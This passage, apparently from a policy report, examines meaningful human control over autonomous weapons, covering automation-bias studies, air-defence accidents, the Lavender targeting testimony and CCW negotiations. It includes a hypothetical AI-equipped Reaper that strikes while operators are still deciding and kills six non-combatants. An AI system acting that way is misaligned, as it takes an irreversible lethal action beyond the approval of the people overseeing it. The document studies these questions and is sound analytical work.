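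Professionals do better, but wrong advice still misleads them. A review of clinical decision support by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation Bias* (2012), pooled several studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases. Half of the doctors saw AI advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, while the doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 85%. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI.

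Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions closer to a captain's in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw ambiguous images, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's answers were random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not soldiers. The images were deliberately hard to read, so it was reasonable to want help, although participants had no good reason to think the robot could read them any better.

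The largest study with a military task had more complicated results. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much participants relied on the advice.

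This suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator worse by replacing a beginner's caution with unjustified confidence. The study can't prove that, because it compared different people at one time and trained no one. Its participants were also members of the public answering a survey, and soldiers may behave differently when a mistake could kill their friends.

### When people trust a machine too little

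People can also cause deaths by rejecting good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed people forecasts by a statistical model and by a human. Those who had seen the model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People seem to forgive a human's mistakes more easily than a model's.

The US military reacted to its second Patriot accident in a similar way. Hawley reports that the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Crews facing a ballistic missile often had too little time to ask permission, so in his view this took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. Hawley also warns that operators who interfere too much during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

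How often people overrule a machine is a poor measure of their control over it. An operator who rejected a tenth of its recommendations at random would look independent but stop only about a tenth of its mistakes. A better measure is how much more often the operator rejects bad recommendations than good ones.

### The operator's job, and the operator's blame

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including those involving the Patriot system and the USS Vincennes. They found that automation had left operators with a role that was small but extremely hard to perform. An operator may do nothing for hours and then have to judge within seconds whether a complex system has made a mistake. This is difficult because operators often do not fully understand how the system reaches its conclusions, they know too little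 about what is happening around them, and they have too little time to think.

A general whom Hawley advised described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The United States had long required its air defence systems to remain under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. According to Hawley, developers and users would claim to meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

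Bode and Watts argue that states have quietly set a low standard for human control by using such systems for decades. Their evidence on what operators have to do is strong, but accidents are a biased sample. An operator who cancels a bad engagement leaves far less of a record, so we can't tell from these cases how often supervision succeeds. The accidents do show that having a supervisor at the controls is little guarantee against a bad engagement.

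In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator in this position can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. She took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though that part protects the people inside. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, people blamed the operators even though automation had limited what they could understand and do.

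The military cases fit this only in part. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the director had done what the Army trained its crews to do. But Central Command said nobody would face discipline. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, and Rogers later received a medal. Early press reports did blame the crew instead of Aegis.

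In these cases, armed forces were more likely to excuse everyone than to scapegoat the operators. As with the Reaper strike of 2011, a human's approval did not settle who was responsible. The RAF board listed causes of the Tornado's loss ranging from Patriot's software criteria to the routing of aircraft, and most of the decisions that led to the loss were made well before the crew's last minute.

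### Twenty seconds for a name

Decision-support systems raise the same questions, even though they don't fire weapons. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war, and that officers had often treated its output almost like a human decision.

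One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, before authorising an attack. At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The sources also said the army had checked a sample by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Confirming that somebody was male would have caught very few of those errors, because it did not test whether he was a militant.

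The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own orders. Hurried officers may not have carried out the careful review the army required, which could explain part of the disagreement. But the two sides also contradict each other about what the software did.

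People outside the army have not been able to examine the software, the sample behind the 90% figure or the records of individual approvals, so they cannot say how many of the people on the list the army attacked, how many deaths resulted from wrong identifications, or how common the 20-second review was. Several sources described a similar pattern, which makes it hard to attribute to one officer's carelessness. But their account is still testimony, and the figures in it are not verified measurements.

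If the testimony is accurate, a person approved each attack but added almost nothing to the decision. This would be like Article 36's example of a person pressing a fire button when a light comes on, except that the person responds to a name on a screen. A rule that applied only to weapons that select their own targets would not prevent this.

### What makes supervision work better?

Training is the remedy armed forces turn to most readily. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the computer, but no better at noticing problems it had missed. In the same experiment, crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did.

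After 2003 the Army changed its Patriot training to include incidents like the two accidents and taught operators how to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the courses much longer. As a unit prepared for a test of new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team found that it was completing its training events without reaching the required standard. In the test, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley wants longer practice with difficult and unexpected cases because crews who learn only routine drills, much like the software, fail when events don't follow the expected pattern.

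In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This supports Article 36's inclusion of accountability among its conditions for control. But the participants expected to explain themselves soon afterwards, and a soldier who expects the army to excuse any mistake made within the rules may not respond in the same way.

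More time helps only if people can use it. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, asked 28 pathologists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. In the Tornado's case, a short delay would probably have helped because the aircraft was about to change course. If its symbol had stayed the same, the crew would have learned nothing from another minute of looking at it.

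Changes to the display can make people think more. After the Vincennes, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that the large screens on Aegis ships show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that a captain need not depend on someone shouting it. The recommendation was sensible but untested. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested different designs using decisions about healthier meals. Some of the 199 participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the computer's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed bad advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, which matters if the users are officers who can ask for something easier.

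The timing of the advice matters in other settings too. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed participants' decisions more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards.

Deciding first helps only someone who has her own evidence, which the Patriot crews mostly lacked. The Army no longer thought two people in a van should run an engagement, so it responded with a new coordination centre that would combine information from more sources. But extra sources do not help if they fail at the same time. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both aviators ejected safely. According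 to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, one account of the Navy's investigation said the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The radar plane overhead, which might have corrected the mistake, was also having trouble.

The captain with the ten-second veto has a camera, which gives her some evidence of her own. To benefit from it, she would need to study the road and decide what she was looking at before the software marked a target.

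## Why do critics reject or replace the concept?

The proposed standards for human control can lead to very different verdicts on the same weapon. The three cases compared here are a Reaper whose crew strikes a vehicle they have been watching, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode at sea, and a Harpy that spends two hours searching for radars over land. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows from a standard's wording, because those who proposed the standard did not judge that weapon or its type.

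| Standard | Reaper strike | Phalanx | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's four elements | Controlled, if the crew knows enough about who is nearby (inferred) | Probably controlled (inferred) | Probably not controlled (inferred) |
| Horowitz and Scharre's three components | Controlled | Controlled | Depends on what its users know about the area (inferred) |
| Sharkey's levels | Level 1, ideal (inferred) | Level 4 at best, unacceptable (inferred) | Level 5, unacceptable (inferred) |
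| US standard | No senior review (inferred) | No senior review | Senior review, which it could pass or fail (inferred) |

The Reaper passes almost everywhere. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that drones have a person in control of any use of weapons at all times.

Only Sharkey's scale rules out Phalanx. Horowitz and Scharre considered defences of this type controlled, and counted at least 30 countries that had them. The Department of Defense exempted those that defend crewed ships from senior review. Article 36 would probably not rule Phalanx out, judging by the questions it drew up for government weapon reviewers in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017). Reviewers would ask what else might match the target profile, whether the area and time are small enough for a commander to judge, and whether anyone can switch the weapon off. Phalanx's target profile is broad enough to fit a friendly aircraft,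 but the gun covers only a few kilometres and its crew can stop it. Article 36 accepted that tighter limits on area and time could make up for a broader profile.

The Harpy, by contrast, has a narrow target profile, covers a large area and cannot be stopped after launch. Horowitz and Scharre accept some weapons that nobody can recall, as long as trained operators understand how they will behave. Scharre sounded more cautious a year later, when CNAS (2016) introduced a briefing by him and Kelley Sayler by saying that weapons free to select targets over a wide area would raise new legal, ethical and safety questions. CNAS was describing future weapons, but the Harpy fits the description. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, are less worried about Iron Dome than about a newer Harpy, which they call problematic because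 it can search for up to nine hours, during which civilians may come into view.

Unlike the others, the US standard specifies who must approve a weapon and lets those officials decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

### Is the phrase too vague?

The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all support the principle but interpret it differently. The first thinks a person must approve each action the weapon takes. The second is satisfied if an operator can watch and veto. The third thinks that programming the weapon is enough control, a standard that even the Harpy meets. Crootof cites a report that an American delegate implied something similar in 2014, namely that people would of course control autonomous weapons, since people program them.

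More detailed definitions still leave room for dispute. Crootof expects states that adopt Horowitz and Scharre's components to argue about what counts as an "informed" decision, "sufficient" information or "proper" training. The British Reaper crew who killed four Afghan civilians in 2011 had a live picture of the trucks they attacked. They may have met Sharkey's condition of "full" awareness if it requires only such a picture and time to study it, but they failed it if it requires knowing who is in or near a truck.

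Crootof nevertheless thinks the vagueness of "meaningful human control" may be its strength. States often agree on a general principle first and argue about its content later. For example, they could all accept that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. The laws of war already forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, a rule that is vague but clearly excludes the extreme cases. She expects states to clarify what meaningful human control requires as they apply it in their reviews of new weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise credit the term's "constructive ambiguity" with helping to reduce disagreement between governments.

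The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is a poor reason to prefer the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no clearer. Human Rights Watch complained that the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its 2012 policy missed a chance to clear up the policy's ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association noted that the revision again left the phrase unexplained.

One of Crootof's own examples shows that a vague rule can fail to settle a dispute over a particular weapon. Campaigners argued that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covered anti-personnel mines, but the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The campaigners got their ban through a separate treaty instead. A phrase that everyone can accept may get negotiations started, but states would still have to write a more specific rule to decide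 whether anyone may use a Harpy.

### Whose control?

Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, objects that the debate concentrates on the operator. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argues that any analysis of human control should centre on military targeting practice. She gives an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

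An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the aim points and a recommendation of which bombs to use. The pilot flies within range of the compound. The bomb's computer indicates when to release, and the pilot presses a switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot will probably never see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or consider whether the attack is legal.

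Before this pilot acts, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined the compound and approved the attack. The pilot is close to the person who presses a fire button when a light comes on only if we ignore those earlier steps. Ekelhof concludes that we should ask how the whole military organisation controls its important targeting decisions. She calls this "distributed control". She would keep meaningful human control as a possible threshold for acceptable behaviour, but only if people apply it to the whole process. Otherwise, she argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, nobody knows what the concept means in practice.

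The criticism applies better to Sharkey's scale than to the other standards. Horowitz and Scharre expect pilots to rely on other people's decisions, and Article 36 looks for control before, during and after an attack. Article 36 (2016) accepted that the necessary information may come from a large system of people and machines, but insisted that it be brought together somewhere so that a person can make an informed judgement. Ekelhof doubts that there is usually a single judgement of this kind. Several people make critical choices at different times, some before anyone has picked a weapon.

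Her example works because somebody studied that particular compound. The people who launch a Harpy may know the area well, but it is possible that nobody at any stage has looked at the radar it will hit. In that case, distributed control would not provide the missing information about the radar, because it can only combine what the people involved already know.

Lena Trabucco, who specialises in AI and international law, extends the argument to a weapon's designers. In the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, she imagines an AI-equipped Reaper that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks its operators for permission to strike, but fires with one second left while they are still deliberating, and kills six non-combatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operators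 had control, because developers had set the limits on the drone's behaviour and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

Looking at control in stages, as Trabucco does, is a good way to find the decision that mattered most. Somebody decided before the flight to let the drone fire without an answer. But Trabucco does not say how much control each stage must provide, and she denies that the stages simply add up to meaningful control.

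She also objects that requiring an operator to approve each attack gives up the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having. But her own example shows the drawback of that speed, since the extra seconds for approval may be worth missing the shot when civilians are nearby.

### Does existing law already cover it?

Trabucco also objects on legal grounds. She writes that the law of armed conflict requires weapons and methods to comply with its rules but does not explicitly require human control, so a weapon that passes its legal review does not have to meet a separate test of control. She adds that commanders must already gather information about a target, which makes the first of Article 36's original requirements redundant. The United States and Russia have both argued at the CCW that existing law is sufficient.

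Anderson and Waxman go further, writing in a passage Crootof quotes that the standard is in some important respects "quite at odds with the fundamental structure" of the law of armed conflict. They care about greater compliance with the rules that already protect people. Crootof also cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who argued in 2010 that the law needs no independent requirement of "humanity" because its existing rules already balance humanity against military necessity. The same reasoning would count against an independent requirement of control.

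Crootof shows how more control could make an attack more dangerous. In one example, a commander can destroy a target with a precision-guided munition or send a bomber with a crew. ICRAC's 2014 standards might rule out the munition, because they require full awareness of the target area and a way to abort. But the munition is safer for the attackers, who stay at a distance, and for civilians, because its accuracy allows the attackers to use less force. Crootof would therefore treat distinction, proportionality and precautions as minimum requirements. States could add a requirement of human control, but should reject any version that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

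Her floor is sensible when the commander knows which option is safer. Perhaps nobody knows this about a new autonomous weapon, in which case requiring human control could serve as a precaution until there is better evidence.

Article 36 replies to the wider objection by arguing that the law already assumes human judgement. Whether something is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time, and people have to judge this case by case. In its view, programming that judgement into a machine in advance gives up a responsibility that the law assigns to people. It also argues that reviewers cannot fill gaps in the law, since their job is to check weapons against existing rules.

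In 2017 Article 36 proposed combining the two approaches. A treaty would require meaningful human control, and national reviewers would check whether each weapon allowed it. They would have to repeat the review when armed forces connected existing equipment in a new way. For example, if an armed drone under direct human control began receiving targets from a separate computer, they would need to review the drone and the computer together.

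Trabucco is right that the law does not explicitly require human control. The concept's supporters disagree about its legal status. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some see it as a way of complying with existing rules, some as a new rule with the same standing as proportionality, and some as a rule that was always implicit because nobody could use force without direct human control. But the claim that existing law suffices is weakest where that law is unclear. The law sets no limit on the size of a single attack, so two reviewers could apply it in good faith and disagree about a two-hour search by a Harpy.

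Crootof rejects the argument by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic that requiring human control would avoid a gap in accountability. She argues that a well-tested weapon in trained hands could still do something nobody foresaw, and international criminal law could not punish anyone who had not wilfully done wrong. She proposes making states pay compensation for such "war torts", whether or not any individual is guilty. This would give victims a remedy that a rule about control cannot guarantee, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must answer for each death.

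### What if machines obeyed the law better?

If only compliance with the law matters, a machine that complied better than soldiers would be the better choice. Ronald Arkin started from soldiers' poor record of obeying the laws of war. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, he argued that a machine might do better because programmers could make it more cautious about opening fire, it might aim more precisely, and it would have none of the fear, anger or frustration that leads soldiers to commit crimes.

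Arkin did not claim that anyone had built such a machine or assume that the project would succeed. He wrote of "daunting problems", including the need for software much better at telling targets apart. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this to mean that existing and foreseeable weapons fall short of properly trained, conscientious soldiers in many situations.

Arkin and Sharkey agreed on much of what machines could not yet do, but disagreed about what research might achieve and whether a machine should ever make the hardest judgements.

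The comparison also depends on which soldiers the machine is compared with. A machine might do better than frightened, exhausted troops at a checkpoint and worse than a rested drone crew with an hour to watch a house. A fair test would give people and machines the same scenes, including wounded and surrendering fighters, and count both the people they wrongly attacked and the threats they missed. Good results against radars or missiles would be weak evidence of how a machine would treat people.

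Even if Arkin is right that machines could show more restraint than soldiers, it does not follow that machines should select targets. Software that never panics could check a soldier's decision and block a shot at a hospital, without being able to start an attack. This would keep much of the benefit he hoped for. It would not help when a person cannot react in time to fire, but the argument for automatic fire in those cases depends on speed, not on machines obeying the law better than people.

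### Should a machine ever select a person to kill?

Other critics think human control is too weak a demand. ICRAC's 2012 essay proposed that a treaty start from the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill". It said that almost everyone who considered the idea of a machine making that decision found it abhorrent, and expressed hope that this reaction could drive a global campaign.

Two of the best-known advocates of this view are Christof Heyns, who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Heyns warned in 2013 that the matter could "quite literally, be taken out of human hands" and called for national moratoriums. Horowitz and Scharre cite him for the view that these decisions are moral judgements, so people should make them even if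 machines could do so lawfully. Asaro derives a requirement of human judgement from the rights to dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents.

The argument from dignity is roughly that anyone who proposes to end a person's life must take its value into account, and only someone who understands what death means can do this. A machine that matches a body to a target profile does not understand death, so letting it select the person treats a human being as an object to process. On this view, the victim is wronged even if they are an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed, and even if a human would have fired the same shot.

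Some accounts of control allow this. Suppose a commander sets a gun to shoot anyone who enters a fenced minefield at night. She knows the ground, has confirmed that no civilians can get in, and can switch the gun off. If the gun could also recognise surrender, this arrangement could meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, but the gun would still select people to kill. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cite dignity as a reason to require meaningful human control, but they mean control over selecting and engaging targets, which comes much closer to requiring a person to choose each victim.

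One objection to the dignity argument is that ordinary weapons don't show victims this respect either. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it. Defenders can answer that the gunner, or an officer, has at least decided to attack those people in that place. This answer works if somebody has observed the trench, but it is weaker for shells fired at a crossroads in case anyone is there. Defenders must either condemn that practice too or explain why it is different.

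Another reply is that people may give their victims no more thought than a machine does, as the testimony about Lavender suggests. If so, human approval is not enough to respect someone's dignity. But that respect may still be necessary, and one could conclude that killing by machine and killing with thoughtless human approval are both wrong.

If the machine decides nothing and only carries out a process, as Article 36 holds, then the complaint applies to the commander instead. She has decided to kill whoever fits the profile without knowing that any particular person would be there.

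The most difficult reply to the argument from dignity is that rejecting the machine could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in four of every 100 attacks and that a machine would do so in two. Anyone who rejects the machine on grounds of dignity alone then has to accept two more civilian deaths for every 100 attacks. People would disagree about whether to accept this, and no test of the machine could settle the disagreement. Some would accept the deaths, as people accept that police may not torture suspects even when it might save lives. Others would say that the two civilians had more interest in surviving than in having a human select them.

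Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons with nobody in or on the loop, but thinks some weapons with a human supervisor may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions.

Blanchard and Goussac report that the autonomous weapons of the early 2010s had not caused significant legal or ethical concern, particularly among the public. This and ICRAC's claim of nearly universal repugnance can both be true, because nearly all those weapons attacked objects, whereas ICRAC was asking about killing people. The distinction between attacking objects and killing people is not always clear, though. Phalanx targets missiles, which carry no one, but a Harpy that homes in on a radar can also kill the soldiers operating that radar.

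### Facts, law and values

Better evidence could resolve some of these disputes and would make no difference to others:

| Question | Type of dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would a machine wrongly attack fewer people than soldiers would? | Facts | Tests in the same conditions, then combat records |
| Do supervisors stop bad attacks and allow good ones? | Facts | Experiments that include false targets |
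| How much ground and time can one attack cover? | Law | A treaty, or consistent practice by states |
| Does the law require human control as a separate duty? | Law | A treaty, or practice that states accept as binding |
| May a machine select people if it makes fewer mistakes? | Values | No test or legal text, though states can still agree on a rule |

People sometimes answer one type of question with evidence about another. A machine that recognised civilians perfectly would remove one of Sharkey's objections but would not affect Asaro's. If every state signed a treaty requiring human control, Anderson and Waxman would have lost the legal argument, but they could still be right that the rule leads to more deaths.

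The Harpy raises all three types of question. The factual question is how often civilians are close to the radars it hits. The legal question is whether a two-hour search counts as one attack. The question of values is whether it matters that nobody chose the particular soldiers who die beside the radar, and this question would remain even if the Harpy never hit the wrong radar.

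## What have governments agreed about human control?

The parties to the CCW have been trying for more than a decade to agree on a rule for autonomous weapons, which states can do even if they disagree about the values behind it. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible international instrument on these weapons. The elements call for "control and human judgement" but omit the word "meaningful", which was in Article 36's original demand. They are not binding, and in November the parties gave themselves two more years to turn them into an instrument.

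### From guiding principles to "context-appropriate"

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The principles call the human role "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. How much interaction is needed depends on the setting and on what the weapon can do. The only control the principles mention is a responsible chain of human command and control, which armies already have.

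A navy could easily meet that standard regardless of what its weapons shot. If engineers tested a Phalanx gun, officers trained its crew and a captain switched it on, people would have interacted with it at three stages.

The group's 2023 report was more specific. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the report said that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations. It also said that states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law.

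That November the parties told the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" and to leave open what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). It could be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of practice. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. The delegations spent 30 days on it in formal meetings over three years.

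By mid-2025 the draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It resembles the "context-appropriate human involvement" that Britain adopted in 2022 and has the flexibility that American officials liked in "appropriate levels of human judgment". In den Bosch asked delegations what they meant by the draft's phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that he asked, for example, whether the term acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected a target.

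The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It lists five measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and having due regard for ethics.
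- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
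- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures cover much of what Article 36 and SIPRI had recommended, but they contain no numbers. The captain's munition searches sixteen square kilometres for two hours and can strike once. She has therefore limited its area, duration and number of engagements, but she cannot tell from the draft whether those limits are tight enough. The measure on deactivation is also easier to meet than it looks. The Harpy might meet it because it destroys itself if it finds no target, even though nobody can call it back.

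A separate, stricter clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances. This would probably stop the captain from launching beside the village, though it mostly restates law that already binds her.

### Which word does "human" belong to?

The group held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Early in the week, In den Bosch proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" describes the judgement but not necessarily the control.

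According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said it wanted the change because treating human judgement and control as a single concept invites people to read it as ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Israel thinks that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising it throughout. The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition, and they are not official records.

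Britain also supported the new word order. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human, and the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that compliance may require. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Greece's reason was that the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercised the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both words.

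Delegations also disagreed about how long control has to last. One proposed addition would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy. It also argued that nobody could intervene meaningfully against a missile arriving within seconds.

On this point the ICRC was closer to Israel and Singapore than its support for a treaty might suggest. It told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC considers that existing law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

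The new word order changes little for a weapon such as Phalanx, whose users could already claim to control it by setting its limits and switching it on. But a government can now argue more easily that a programmed boundary or a self-destruct timer is itself the control, and that the phrase requires humans to contribute only the judgement behind that control.

### Paragraph 25: what a weapon is capable of

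Paragraph 25 of the final report describes which weapons the elements cover. A few hours before the group adopted it, In den Bosch stated for the record how delegations had understood it, according to a United Nations transcript. The paragraph is a "working characterization" based on what a weapon can do. The words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so the weapon's intended purpose and main function do not matter. Some delegations had proposed tests based on purpose or function, but the group did not adopt them.

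The December text used the word "can", which already pointed to capability, but it left more room to argue that a weapon's purpose mattered. On the chair's reading, a gun with both a manual and an automatic mode falls within the characterisation even when its crew uses only the manual one. That would cover Phalanx and Patriot, as well as the South Korean sentry gun if its software had an autonomous setting, regardless of how Samsung said soldiers used it. The rest of the elements apply to any weapon that is covered, but being covered does not make it unlawful.

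Targets that people choose in advance were harder to deal with. The December text says that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The final version adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets". When delegations asked what that meant, In den Bosch answered that it is a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. But if people supply only a category of targets and the system works out which objects in it to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

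This settles the old question of whether a homing munition that searches for tanks is autonomous. It is, unless officers have identified a particular column for it to attack. The captain's loitering munition is also autonomous, because she gives it only a profile and a square. The Pentagon made almost the same distinction in 2023, using almost the same example, which may have made this one easier for the United States to accept.

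During the drafting, one delegation objected to language about the "moment of engagement", according to another United Nations transcript. It argued that what matters is who determines the target, not when the weapon acts on that decision. Otherwise, a missile fired at a vehicle that an officer had chosen earlier might count as autonomous because nobody confirmed the choice at the moment of engagement.

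Nobody challenged the chair's explanation when he invited comments. The explanation should carry some weight if states later argue about the paragraph, but it is an oral statement about a non-binding text. The paragraph is also provisional, since its third part leaves states free to adopt a different understanding later.

### Paragraph 36: how people are to exercise control

The July 2026 draft put the requirement for human judgement and control in paragraph 36, followed by four measures lettered (a) to (d). In den Bosch split one of the measures in two on 3 September. The paragraph's number changed several times as he added and removed other paragraphs, but by the last evening it was 36 again. When he presented the adopted report a week later, he described "a requirement of control and human judgment" along with a specification of how people exercise it and the relevant measures, according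 to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Early in the final week, delegations debated a version with four measures. Measure (a) dealt with human judgement and the other three with control. Measure (b) covered limits on target types, area and duration. Under (c), only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and under (d), people had to be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The clause on mission parameters became 36(d) after the chair split one measure.

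Delegations argued more about whether states had to take all of these measures than about what the measures should be. The ICRC said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, that they reflect existing military practice, and that two of them require only that the user be able to do something. Canada thought that the measures depended on context and were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional.

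Bangladesh had a point, but making the measures compulsory would not have made them strict. A state that let a weapon search 400 square kilometres of farmland would still have met a requirement to limit the search area. At the invented error rate used earlier, a search of that size would produce two wrong attacks on average. Unless a maximum area is set for a given kind of weapon and setting, an inspector can check that a limit exists but not that it is low enough.

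### What the drafters removed

Several provisions of the December text did not survive:

| December 2025 text | What happened to it | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgement" | Proposed by the chair; Israel and Britain in favour |
| States shall refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Deleted on 3 September | The chair, after some delegations rejected "shall" |
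| Use only against military objects | Gone by the July draft | Not publicly known |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted | Not recorded state by state |
| States must take the rules into account in design and development | References to design and development deleted | Not recorded state by state |
| Compliance with international law, "in particular IHL" | Narrowed to the law that applies in armed conflict | United States, with support from Britain and Canada; Israel wanted IHL alone |

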